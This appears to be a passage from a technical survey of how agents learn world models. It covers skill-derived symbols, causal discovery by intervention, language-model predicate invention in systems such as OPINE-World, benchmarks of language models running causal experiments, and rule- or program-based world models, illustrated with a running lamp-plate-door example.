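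### Deriving symbols from skills

An agent can also choose which distinctions to make based on what it can do. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) assumes that the agent already has a set of skills, such as walking to a place, and needs to judge whether a sequence of them will work. To do this, it must know the states in which each skill works (its precondition) and the states the skill can lead to (its effect). *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that symbols for preconditions and effects are necessary and sufficient for planning with such skills.

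For example, a corridor might have a plate 3 metres along and a doorway at 6 metres. The raw state includes the agent's position x, the angle of the door, and thousands of other numbers about light and wallpaper. For simplicity, we assume the catch never sticks.

| Skill | Works when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the plate | x is below 6 | x is between 2.9 and 3.1 |
| Press the plate | x is between 2.8 and 3.2 | the door's angle is between 80° and 90° |
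| Walk through the door | x is below 6 and the angle is above 60° | x is between 7 and 8 |

Each skill changes some variables and leaves the rest as they were. Suppose the agent starts at 5 metres with the door shut. After walking to the plate, it is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, and pressing works anywhere in that range. After pressing, it is still on the near side of the door and the door's angle is at least 80°, so it can walk through. If it skips the press, the door stays at 0° and it can't walk through.

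To test any plan, the agent only has to check at each step whether every state it might be in satisfies the next action's precondition, so the sets in the table are sufficient. We can call them "at the plate", "door open" and so on, although the agent doesn't need these names. The sets are also necessary, because with only "near side" and "far side" the agent could not distinguish pressing at 3 metres, which works, from pressing at 5 metres, which does not. The wallpaper appears in no precondition or effect, so it gets no symbol.

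The agent can learn by practice the set of states where each skill works and the set of states it leads to. It tries each skill in many states, records the outcomes, and trains a classifier on them. Each symbol is then a test of whether the raw state belongs to one of these sets, so the agent needs no separate step to link symbols to observations.

If the catch sometimes sticks, a set of possible outcomes is not enough, because it leaves out how likely each one is. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) lets each symbol stand for a probability distribution over states, so the agent can calculate a plan's chance of success. If the agent stops in the right place 95% of the time and a press then opens the door 90% of the time, the plan works with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

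An agent's skills limit which symbols it can learn, so an agent that can't pick things up will have no symbol for "light enough to lift". The symbols may also be useless in other tasks because they are tied to the one in which the agent learned them, which *Learning Portable Representations* calls a major shortcoming. For example, "between 2.8 and 3.2 metres" doesn't help the agent find the plate in a corridor where the plate is at 5 metres, but "within 20 centimetres of the plate" would still apply.

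An agent can also work in the other direction, from symbols to skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts from given predicates, such as HandEmpty(robot) and Grasped(robot, stick), and learns skills that make one predicate true when another holds. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both symbols and skills from raw demonstrations, so neither has to be given in advance.

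### When are the variables the right ones?

A state description can support good predictions even if its variables don't match the ones that the environment's mechanisms act on. Causal representation learning, a research programme that Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, aims to recover those variables from images or other raw data. Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Agents Meet Causality* that this is impossible in general without further assumptions.

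Suppose we have a large collection of pictures of a panel with two switches, each up in half the pictures, independently of the other. We could describe each picture by the positions of the left and right switches, or by the position of the left switch and whether the two switches agree. Both descriptions use two independent variables that each take their two values equally often, and either is enough to reconstruct every picture, so more pictures of the same kind will not help us choose between them. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result for unsupervised learning, where the learner has observations but no labels.

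A person would pick out the switches as the real variables because of what they already know about switches. Researchers have tried many assumptions that could take the place of this knowledge in a program, including limits on how variables can produce images, sparse causal graphs, several views of the same scene, and labels for some of the variables.

Interventions can also settle the question. Suppose we have a video in which the switches stay put unless someone moves them, and a label marks when a hand has moved one variable and left the other alone. When the hand flips the left switch, only one variable changes in the first description. In the second, both the left switch and the answer to "do they agree?" change, which contradicts the label and rules out that description. The remaining choices, such as whether to write "up" as 1 or 0, are harmless.

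CITRIS, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses sequences labeled with the variables that each action affected. Their later method, BISCUIT, replaces these labels with a record of the agent's actions, such as the coordinates where a robot touched something. Gkountouras and colleagues give its two main assumptions. The first is that an action either affects a given variable or does not, with a distinct pattern for each variable. The second is that these patterns vary over time. If the robot sometimes touches one switch and sometimes another, the switches' histories will differ enough to separate them.

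Gkountouras and colleagues connected BISCUIT to a language model. The system turns an image into causal variables, predicts how an action described in words would change them, and reports the result as text. A small set of labelled examples links the variables to words, because causal structure doesn't include the names people use for things, such as "switch". The language model can then try out a plan before acting. The combined system worked better than a language model reasoning alone, especially for long plans, but only in simple simulated environments.

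The setup also assumes that different states always produce different images, which would exclude the plate under the floor. Once someone has wired the lamp on, the image is the same whether or not the plate is pressed (at least while the door is shut), so an encoder given only one frame can't distinguish the two states.

### Letting a language model propose the predicates

Language models have words for doors, keys and obstacles before they receive any observations. A system can use this vocabulary for predicate invention, which means adding a predicate that nobody supplied to the state description. A language or vision-language model takes the agent's observations or a failed plan as input and suggests a distinction that might explain what happened. The system keeps the suggestion if it improves prediction or planning. In VisualPredicator, by Yichao Liang and colleagues, a predicate is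 a short program that can query a vision-language model about an image.

The test matters because the suggestions are often wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games whose rules players must discover for themselves, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that language models kept misinterpreting the games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, a brick-breaking game, and wasted its moves as a result. The models also identified correct details but didn't use them. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, but it never inferred that it should turn the container before dipping it in paint.

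### Revising the vocabulary in OPINE-World

An agent in such a game has to act on a state description whose vocabulary is probably wrong, so it needs a way to notice this. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) builds its system around cases where the same action has different results in what looks like the same situation. In a deterministic world, such a case means the description must be missing something.

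OPINE-World uses one language-model agent to play a game and another to write a program that predicts it. Part of this program turns each frame into a list of provisional objects, each with an identity, a guessed type, and properties such as position, colour and rotation. The system matches objects between frames, can keep track of hidden ones, and may later change an object's type or properties. It also keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas too vague to program, such as a suspicion that colour matters for some object.

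Whenever the player acts, the system records what happened to each object, grouped by the object's type, the action and the context (at first, just the types of its neighbours). Suppose the player has tried to move right ten times. Six times it moved, and four times it stayed where it was. The system estimates the probability q of each effect as

q = (C + 1) / (n + m),

where C is how often that effect occurred, n is the number of observations in the group, and m is the number of different effects seen anywhere in the game, or 2 if there have been fewer. It then measures the group's uncertainty by its normalised entropy,

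η = −(sum of q log q over all effects) / log m,

which is 0 if the effect is certain and 1 if all effects are equally likely. Ontology error is the average of η over all groups, weighted by their numbers of observations.

With two possible effects, the estimates for moving right are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98. The agent that writes the program might propose a new predicate, "there is a wall to the right", which splits the group into six moves that all succeeded and four that all failed. The next table shows the uncertainty before and after the split, and what it would be with ten times as many observations in the same proportions.

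| Description | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wall predicate | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| With the wall predicate | 0.59 | 0.14 |

More evidence hardly reduces the uncertainty while the predicate is missing. Once the predicate is added, the remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of data and soon shrinks. OPINE-World splits observations by a new predicate only if the split lowers the uncertainty by at least 0.05 and produces at least one subgroup with three or more observations, at least 95% of which agree. The program must still reproduce all the recorded moves exactly, because "the position changed" does not specify by how much.

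High uncertainty can mean that the agent has too little data, has put two kinds of object under one type, or has confused two objects between frames. An early abstract of the paper calls ontology error a measure of "object-type adequacy", but according to the full paper, missing context, faulty object extraction and hidden state also raise it. The agent can therefore use ontology error to find where its description fails, but still has to work out why.

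The same records guide exploration. For each pair of object type and action, the system counts the observations, n, and how many showed the most common effect, s. It then draws a random value from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, which represents its belief about how reliable that effect is, and ranks the pairs by one minus this value. On average, an untried action scores 0.5, one with a six-to-four split scores about 0.42, and one that has had the same result twenty times scores about 0.05. The playing agent sees this ranking along with any property values it has never tested. Once the wall predicate has explained the mixed results of moving right, the agent can treat that action as understood and try another.

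If the program already predicts a way to win, the agent can follow that plan instead. It stops at the first wrong prediction and uses the failure as evidence for the next revision of the program. In one game, a pressure plate moved a gate. In the early levels, one press seemed to open the gate permanently, but the agent had never pressed the plate twice without a reset in between. When it did so in the fifth level, the gate moved back, and the agent recorded in its notes why the old explanation was wrong.

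To test the exploration method, Courtis and colleagues removed these records of uncertainty and ran the system again with Claude Opus 4.8. Its score fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and it completed 12 of the 25 games instead of 20. The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, which rewards completing levels in no more actions than first-time human players need. In the nine games where the two systems completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced system observed 449. Both could model nearly everything they had observed (99.9% and 96.4%), so the reduced system's main problem was that it had not observed enough. Sending the agent to random objects one time in ten did not make up for the missing records. With 400 actions per game, this approach scored 39.5%, compared with 53.0% for the reduced system and 66.0% for the full system.

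The ordinary-language notes seem to help as well. On five games, with Opus 4.8 at a lower effort setting, the mean score was 55.8% with the notes and 17.2% without them. Allowing comments in the program raised the score without notes to 37.7%. Each condition had only one run per game, so the sizes of these differences are rough.

Another experiment rotated the direction in which a game's sliding doors moved by 90 degrees after the system had learned the rules. The full system repaired its program by changing about 5 lines on average. A version that had to keep all the rules in one function changed 314 lines, and one that had to attach each rule to an object type changed 230. The type-based version did badly because the agent sometimes chose the wrong types early and then had to undo them. Many effects also involve several objects and don't belong to any one of them. Describing the state in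 terms of objects is useful, but the rules don't have to be organized the same way.

Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World raises Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3%, but the before and after scores appear to come from different sets of games. The high scores are for the 25 public games. The low ones match what the models scored alone on a semi-private set, where ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and, in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 1.5% for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 4.9% on them. The fair comparison for that model is therefore 4.9% to 78.4%, which is still a large improvement. The GPT-5.5 run cost $17,334.

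Ontology error doesn't depend on the goal, so the agent sometimes investigates things irrelevant to winning. The method also assumes that the games are deterministic. In the room with the sticking catch, pressing the plate sometimes fails to open the door for reasons the agent can't discover. OPINE-World would treat these failures as a sign of a missing predicate. It chooses which groups of observations to try to split by multiplying each group's uncertainty by its number of observations, so the more often the agent pressed the plate, the higher a priority the catch would become.

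## How does an agent learn what causes what?

Once an agent has its variables, it still has to work out which of them affect which. Suppose it can see the lamp and the door but not the plate under the floor. After a long time watching, it has found the lamp lit and the door open 45% of the time, the lamp lit and the door shut 5% of the time, and the lamp dark and the door shut the other 50%. At least three accounts fit these records exactly:

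- **The lamp opens the door.** This is the electrician's version of the room, with a light sensor above the door.
- **The door lights the lamp.** The door opens by itself 45% of the time, which always lights the lamp. When the door is shut, the lamp comes on anyway one time in eleven.
- **A hidden plate does both.** This is the room as first described.

Causal models that no amount of watching can tell apart, like these three, are called observationally equivalent.

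Watching sometimes reveals the direction of an arrow. Suppose the room has two visible plates, which people press independently, and pressing either one opens the door. The plates' positions are unrelated over all the records, but they are related among the records where the door is open, because if one plate is up, the other must be down. If the door controlled the plates instead, their positions would be related over all the records too. When the records include every common cause, two graphs are observationally equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same cases of two unlinked variables both pointing to a third.

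### Lighting the lamp by hand

The three accounts make different predictions once the agent interferes.

| What the agent does | What it checks | Lamp opens door | Door lights lamp | Hidden plate does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights the lamp by hand | Is the door open? | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Removes the bulb | Is the door open? | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Holds the door open | Is the lamp lit? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
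| Holds the door shut | Is the lamp lit? | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Say the agent lights the lamp by hand on ten separate occasions and finds the door open on four. To compare two accounts, we multiply together the probabilities that each gives to the ten results:

hidden plate: 0.45⁴ × 0.55⁶ = 0.001135

lamp opens door: 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ = 0.000000656

The first number is about 1,730 times the second, so the evidence favours the hidden plate by that ratio. An agent that initially thought the light sensor 100 times more likely would now favour the plate by about 17 to 1.

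These trials don't distinguish the hidden plate from the explanation that the door lights the lamp, since both give 0.45. The agent has to hold the door open to tell them apart. If the door lights the lamp, the lamp will be lit every time, so a single dark lamp rules this explanation out. If the plate is responsible, the chance of ten lit lamps in a row is 1 in 1,024.

Ten trials are also too few to detect a weak effect. If lighting the lamp raised the door's chance of opening from 0.45 to 0.50, the same four openings in ten would favour "no effect" by only 1.16 to 1.

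According to *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), experiments are sufficient to determine a whole causal graph if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects. This assumes that the graph includes every common cause. The graph of the room does not, which is why lighting the lamp left two explanations possible.

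An agent's actions work as interventions only if nothing hidden influences both the action and the result. If the agent lit the lamp only when it heard the plate click, the door would open nine times in ten and the lamp would look like the cause. The agent can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide when to light the lamp.

### Testing one arrow at a time

Comparing every possible causal graph soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Some methods sample from the more likely graphs, for example with generative flow networks. But an agent that follows a system from moment to moment can split the problem into smaller ones, because causes come before their effects. For each variable at the next moment, the agent can determine which current variables affect it and whether the action does.

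Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts the next position of door A from everything, including the clock. It may then go wrong at a time of day that it never saw in training. To decide whether variable i affects variable j, their method measures how much i adds to the prediction of j when the action and all the other variables are already known:

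average of log [ P(next j | action, all current variables) / P(next j | action, all current variables except i) ].

If this number, the conditional mutual information, is above a small threshold, the method draws an arrow from i to j. Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per pair is enough, given some assumptions about the system.

Suppose that the plate is visible and that the agent sets the lamp by tossing a coin. Leaving the plate out of the model loses 0.76 bits of information about the door, and leaving out the lamp loses none, so only the plate gets an arrow to the door. The same test fails in the undisturbed room, where the lamp is lit exactly when the plate is pressed. Each is redundant once the other is known, so neither gets an arrow. The proof assumes that such perfect coincidences do not occur and that the agent sees the whole state. If the plate were hidden and stayed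 down for several moments, a lit lamp would be a sign that a stuck door might open next, and the test would wrongly draw an arrow from lamp to door.

Wang and colleagues train one network for each variable they want to predict, because training a separate model for every pair would be slow. They build each network so that they can switch off any of its inputs, which lets them compute both probabilities in the formula with the same network.

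In a simulation with ten coloured objects, where changing one object's colour changes others, the method recovered 99% to 100% of the causal graph. The researchers then moved the objects to positions never seen in training, which has no effect on colour. In the version where a colour can depend on several others, the method's accuracy was still 97.3%. A competing model that allows each variable only one cause fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. This kind of shift suits the method best because only irrelevant variables changed.

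On a simulated robot arm, the graph was 90.2% accurate, but that figure is inflated because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them. The method found only 61% of the arrows that exist, although 98% of those it drew were real.

The main alternative is a sparsity penalty, which penalizes the model for every arrow it keeps. The size of the penalty is hard to get right. If it is too large, the model drops causes that matter only in rare events, and if it is too small, the model keeps arrows that reflect only coincidences. Both approaches help only when the world is sparse. Wang and colleagues also tried a small grid where objects push and block one another, so every object's movement depends on every other's. Both approaches correctly learned that everything was connected, so they had no advantage over a dense model.

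### When one mechanism changes

Sparse structure should also let an agent recover from a change in fewer trials. Suppose the world has ten two-valued variables and the catch on the door rusts. A table that predicts the door from all ten variables has 1,024 probabilities, while one that predicts it from the plate alone has two. If the agent needs 20 trials per probability, it needs 20,480 trials to relearn the first table and 40 to relearn the second. The difference is smaller for a neural network, which doesn't store a table and can generalise between similar cases. The agent can also tell what to relearn, since only its predictions about the door have gone wrong.

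This depends on the agent correctly identifying what causes what. An agent that believed the lamp opened the door would mistake a dead bulb for a change in how the door works.

Sometimes the arrows in a causal graph seem to change, even though the underlying law stays the same. Pushing a door opens it when it is unlocked and does nothing when it is locked. A single graph must either include the arrow from "push" to "open" or leave it out, and either choice is wrong some of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the agent learn several graphs, along with a rule for recognising which one applies in the current state. In the door example, the agent has to discover that the lock matters.

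### Choosing the next experiment

Experiments take time, so it matters which one the agent does first. If the agent in the lamp room considers the three accounts equally likely, the most informative experiment in the table is holding the door open, which would reduce its uncertainty by 0.25 bits on average. Removing the bulb would reduce it by 0.22 bits. Lighting the lamp is the obvious thing to try, but it comes third at 0.15 bits, just ahead of holding the door shut at 0.13.

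Zhao and colleagues use a similar idea in larger worlds. The agent keeps a probability for each possible arrow, and its reward for exploring a state is the sum of its uncertainties about the arrows there. An arrow with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.08 bits. The agent then intervenes and checks whether knowing about the intervention improves its prediction of the other variables. If it does, the agent raises the arrow's probability.

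They tested this in a version of the coloured-object world that switches between two graphs, with some of the inputs corrupted. With two corrupted inputs, their method predicted 63% of unfamiliar cases correctly, against 36% for Wang and colleagues' method, which learns a single graph. An earlier method that also learns several graphs scored 58%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing the intervention check lowered the score to 48%, but it made almost no difference in a second version of the world, so the evidence that the experiments themselves helped is mixed.

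An agent rewarded only for surprise can explore the wrong things. In Wang and colleagues' robot experiment, an agent that sought out large prediction errors kept repeating random events. They instead rewarded the agent for reaching states where a model using all the inputs predicted better than a sparse model using only some of them, which suggests that the causal graph is missing an arrow. The graph was 90.2% accurate with this reward and 88.9% with the reward for prediction error.

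### Learning from somebody else's actions

An agent that learns from recordings of an expert instead of experimenting avoids breaking anything, but it can mistake an effect for a cause. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driving video that shows the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the recorded braking well by braking whenever the indicator is on. But when the network drives, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. The network would drive better if it were trained with the dashboard hidden.

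The same thing happens with less contrived inputs. In a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one without it. But the first network drove worse. It covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs to ignore. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used the rewards to estimate how much each input helped. Pong's 30 inputs have over a billion subsets, so they assumed that each input contributes separately and tried only a sample. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. The method works less well if the inputs mix causes with distractions.

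Seven years later, the problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving networks that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. The one general fix is to have an expert correct the agent as it acts, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Otherwise, each case has needed its own fix. Some researchers attribute the failures to the network's own mistakes, which take it into unfamiliar states, rather than to learning the wrong causes. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the indicator becomes misleading only once the network is driving.

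An agent can learn more from recordings if they show somebody experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert in a world of five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The network still earned close to the best possible reward in tests where D was E's strongest cause, although D had never affected E in training. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

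The network had learned how to find causes from records alone, although it still had to do its own experiments in each new world. These records are not purely observational, because somebody intervened to produce them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the internet is full of such material, including scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs. They also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a similar task. Chinchilla could apply the method to a property that had not been the relevant one in any of the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The worlds in these tests were small, and Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning.

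### Can language models find causes by experiment?

Later tests required language models to choose their own experiments. Some use a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that language-model agents reliably recognised rules of the form "either object works" but failed on "both objects together", a bias they share with human adults. Changing one thing at a time cannot reveal the second kind of rule, because neither object lights the machine by itself.

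In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives measurements of some crystals, experiments on another, and then predicts the frequency of a new crystal that obeys the same hidden equations. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored only 0.47, where 1 means it found every arrow and added no false ones. When it also experimented, accuracy fell to 80% but the graph score rose to 0.80. A model can evidently predict an undisturbed crystal well from correlations alone.

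Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own. On graphs with four variables, its predictions improved to 90%, but the causal graphs it inferred got worse, so good evidence did not replace choosing what to test. Agents also often stopped too early, leaving about half their experiments unused. Those that failed often settled on explanations that contradicted their own data. Requiring agents to check their explanation against the data once raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

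*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest of these tests. A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, has started to perform badly. The agent has about 25 controls to work with and 15 experiments in which to find a repair. The simulation assigns the controls' effects at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helps little. To pass, the agent must achieve at least 90% of the improvement possible with the best known repair and explain the causes well enough.

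GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. Scores varied a lot between runs. For example, Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired just over half the systems, nearly as many as Astra did, but it explained the causes poorly.

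Chen and colleagues recorded where each attempt went wrong. The two GPT-6 models tried a useful control in the right direction almost 90% of the time, but only about half their attempts ever included a working repair. The missing piece was usually a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 more often failed to try a useful control in the right direction, because correlations in the records can point the wrong way. When two controls worked mainly in combination, Astra repaired 61% of the systems and Opus 3%, which resembles the difficulty with "both objects together". When two independent faults each caused part of the loss, no model repaired more than 6%.

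Part of the problem was that the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. Giving Astra its full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%. The stronger models did much better on a companion test that told them which causal question to answer. Nine of the 17 models in that test got at least 96% of the basic questions right with at least one version of the agent software. Deciding what to test seems to be harder for the stronger models than interpreting the results.

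### Does the causal structure pay?

A correct causal model is useful to an agent only if it leads to better decisions. The program COMET searches for equations that link the objects on an Atari screen to the game's memory. Dillies and colleagues tested it on Pong and on Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. In Freeway, it correctly found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame. Its rule for the cars' speed also included a memory cell that never changes during play, but when the researchers altered that cell by hand, the speed stayed the same. An intervention of this kind would also have exposed COMET's false rule about the opponent's paddle in Pong. The researchers did not train an agent on the recovered rules, so the results do not show that it would play better. The practical gain so far is that, with access to the exact rules, they could rewrite Pong to run 30 to 100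 times faster.

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested decisions directly in 408 training runs on simulated worlds with 10 or 20 variables. A planner predicts three steps ahead for each of six actions and rejects any action predicted to push a "safety" variable over a limit. The study compares a causal model, which has a small network for each variable and a penalty on arrows, with three common designs that lack this structure. The table gives excess safety violations on a scale where 0 is the result for a planner using the true equations and 1 is the result for a planner using a model in which its actions change nothing.

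| World and action | Causal model, observed variables | Best unstructured model | Causal model, learned variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The training data contained no actions that set two variables at once, so the second and fourth rows test new combinations. Structure should help here because the agent can combine mechanisms it learned separately. The advantage in the first row is within the noise, and the rows for 20 variables come from only two worlds. The causal model's three-step predictions were more accurate than the other models' in all 396 paired comparisons.

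The last column shows results when the model has to construct its own variables. An action that sets the lamp may then set an internal variable that only partly corresponds to the lamp, so the model predicts the effects of the wrong change. Much of the unstructured models' disadvantage also came from how they handled actions. The table reports results for versions that were given the variables each action sets, which helped all of them.

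Learning the graph explains only part of the causal model's advantage. With 500 steps of training data instead of 10,000, the causal model had not yet removed any arrows, but it still did better on the new combinations (0.29 against 0.48 for the best unstructured model). Part of that lead came from how the models handled actions, since it shrank to about 0.08 when the unstructured models were given the variables that each action sets. The rest came from giving each variable its own mechanism. Even with the true graph, the planner did not get close to 0, because it still had to learn the equations from noisy data.

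These worlds suit the causal model unusually well because their equations have the form it assumes. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the method made agents 36 times safer. The original model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the task had tested only the direct effects of actions.

The variety of actions in the training data may matter more than the causal graph a model learns. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) replaced a fraction of expert agents' actions with random ones, which breaks the link between what the experts intend and what happens next. Across 1,240 trained models, those trained with more random actions made better predictions when the agents later behaved differently. At any given level of randomness, the quality of the learned graph made no difference, and a model without a graph did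 just as well. The graph helped only when the agents could see just part of the scene or the layout changed, and a wrong graph was worse than none.

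## How can an agent write the rules of its world as a program?

A causal graph of the room with the lamp records that the plate affects the door, but not what pressing the plate does to the door. It also covers only the plate, lamp and door that the agent saw when it drew the graph. An agent can instead write the mechanism as a general rule, or as a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Such a model applies to doors the agent has never seen, and the agent can run it, test it and edit it line by line.

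### One rule for every door

Suppose a building has many such rooms. Each lamp and each door works from the plate of its own colour, the agent can press the plates itself, and for now the catches never stick. Three rules describe the building:

press(P), same_colour(P, L) → lit(L)

press(P), same_colour(P, D) → open(D)

light(L) → lit(L)

The second rule means that if the agent presses plate P, and door D has the same colour, then D is open at the next moment. The third covers lighting a lamp by hand. Anything that no rule mentions stays as it was, as in STRIPS. The same model as a short Python function looks like this:

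```
def step(room, action, target):
    if action == "press":
        for lamp in room.lamps:
            if lamp.colour == target.colour:
                lamp.lit = True
        for door in room.doors:
            if door.colour == target.colour:
                door.open = True
    if action == "light":
        target.lit = True
    return room
```

Both versions apply to the tenth door as well as the first, because P, L and D are variables and the loop runs over every door in the room. They also cover a room with thirty doors, or one with two red doors and no lamp. However, if the tenth door has a handle and isn't affected by the plates, the rule still gives an answer for it, but a wrong one.

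The function also predicts the battery case correctly. Its lines about doors don't depend on whether a lamp is lit, so lighting a lamp by hand leaves every door as it was. But a function for the electrician's version, with its light sensors, would fit a record of plate presses just as well. A model written as code is therefore causal only if its lines match the mechanisms of the world.

### Choosing the shortest explanation

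After seeing a few doors open, an agent could also store a separate line for each, such as press(plate1) → open(door1). To choose between models, it can use the minimum description length principle, which means picking the one with the smallest total length, counting both the model and whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data.

If each name and variable counts as one symbol, the general rule for doors has seven symbols (press, P, same_colour, P, D, open, D) and each special case has four. For one door, the special case is shorter. For two doors, the general rule is shorter, with 7 symbols against 8, and for ten doors it has 7 against 40. If the seventh of those ten doors is nailed shut, the agent can add the condition "D is not door7" for three more symbols, and the rule is still shorter, with 10 against 36. The count depends on the vocabulary, since an agent with no predicate for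 "same colour" would need extra symbols to define one.

The same scheme also covers chance events. Recording an event that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less likely events take more bits. Suppose the catch sticks in 10 out of 100 presses. A model that gives the door a 0.9 chance of opening on each press needs about 47 bits to record what happened, plus a few for the number 0.9. A model that lists the ten failed presses by number needs 66 bits for the list and makes no prediction about press 101.

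An early system with this kind of trade-off is the one by Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks* (unrelated to Schema, a game-playing system of 2026). Its rules are templates that can apply to any object, and each says that certain conditions now lead to a certain property at the next moment. The learner tries to minimise

average prediction error + C × (number of conditions in all the rules).

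The constant C is hard to choose. In a room with ten doors of different colours, a model with no rules predicts that nothing ever opens. It is wrong about only one door per press, an error of 0.1. The correct rule makes no errors but has two conditions, so it scores better only if C is below 0.05.

Finding the best set of rules exactly is too slow, so Kansky and colleagues add rules one at a time. Each new rule must explain something the earlier ones missed, without making a wrong prediction on the recorded data. After training on the video game Breakout, the system could play versions with an extra wall or a shifted paddle without further training. But the method requires the same situation to always lead to the same result. For example, if a door's catch stuck just once, the method would reject the true rule about doors.

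### Searching without a language model

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, searched over descriptions of whole video games. Their agent, EMPA, uses Bayes' rule to score each description, multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the recorded play. Taking −log₂ of that product gives the sum of two lengths, one for the description and one for the play given that description, so the method is closely related to minimum description length. With only ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, and identifying one takes about 125 bits. A short period of play can supply that much information if the agent chooses informative actions. EMPA therefore plans to bring together kinds of object that it has never seen touch.

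EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of a person's on 79 of 90 games. A standard neural network method was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with random actions, it failed badly in games that require a long sequence of steps before any reward. EMPA had a large head start, though, because it received a list of objects instead of an image, and its language already included ideas such as pushing, picking up and destroying.

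Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention*, give their agent much less. They use meta-interpretive learning, in which a program builds rules from a few templates that leave even the predicates open. One template is

Q(x, z), R(z, y) → P(x, y).

Replacing all three letters with "at" gives McCarthy's rule about the desk at home. The agent can also fill a slot with a predicate it invents and defines with another rule, then reuse it later.

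After every step, the agent looks for new rules to explain any change that its existing rules did not predict, and deletes any rule that predicted a change that did not happen. In a small game in which the player must get past lava, it had settled on 43 rules by step 23, and 28 of them defined new predicates. One of these predicates corresponded to moving, and the agent used it in the rules for where the player ends up and for dying in lava. It reached the goal on its second attempt, after dying once. PPO, a widely used neural network method for reinforcement learning, first succeeded on attempt 129. The same rules worked on a larger grid without further learning.

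This evidence comes from one game, and people chose the templates and the types of the basic predicates. Nothing has yet contradicted the surviving rules, but this does not show that they are causal. Deleting a rule after one failure also works only in a deterministic world. If a door's catch stuck one time in ten, the true rule about doors would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten presses.

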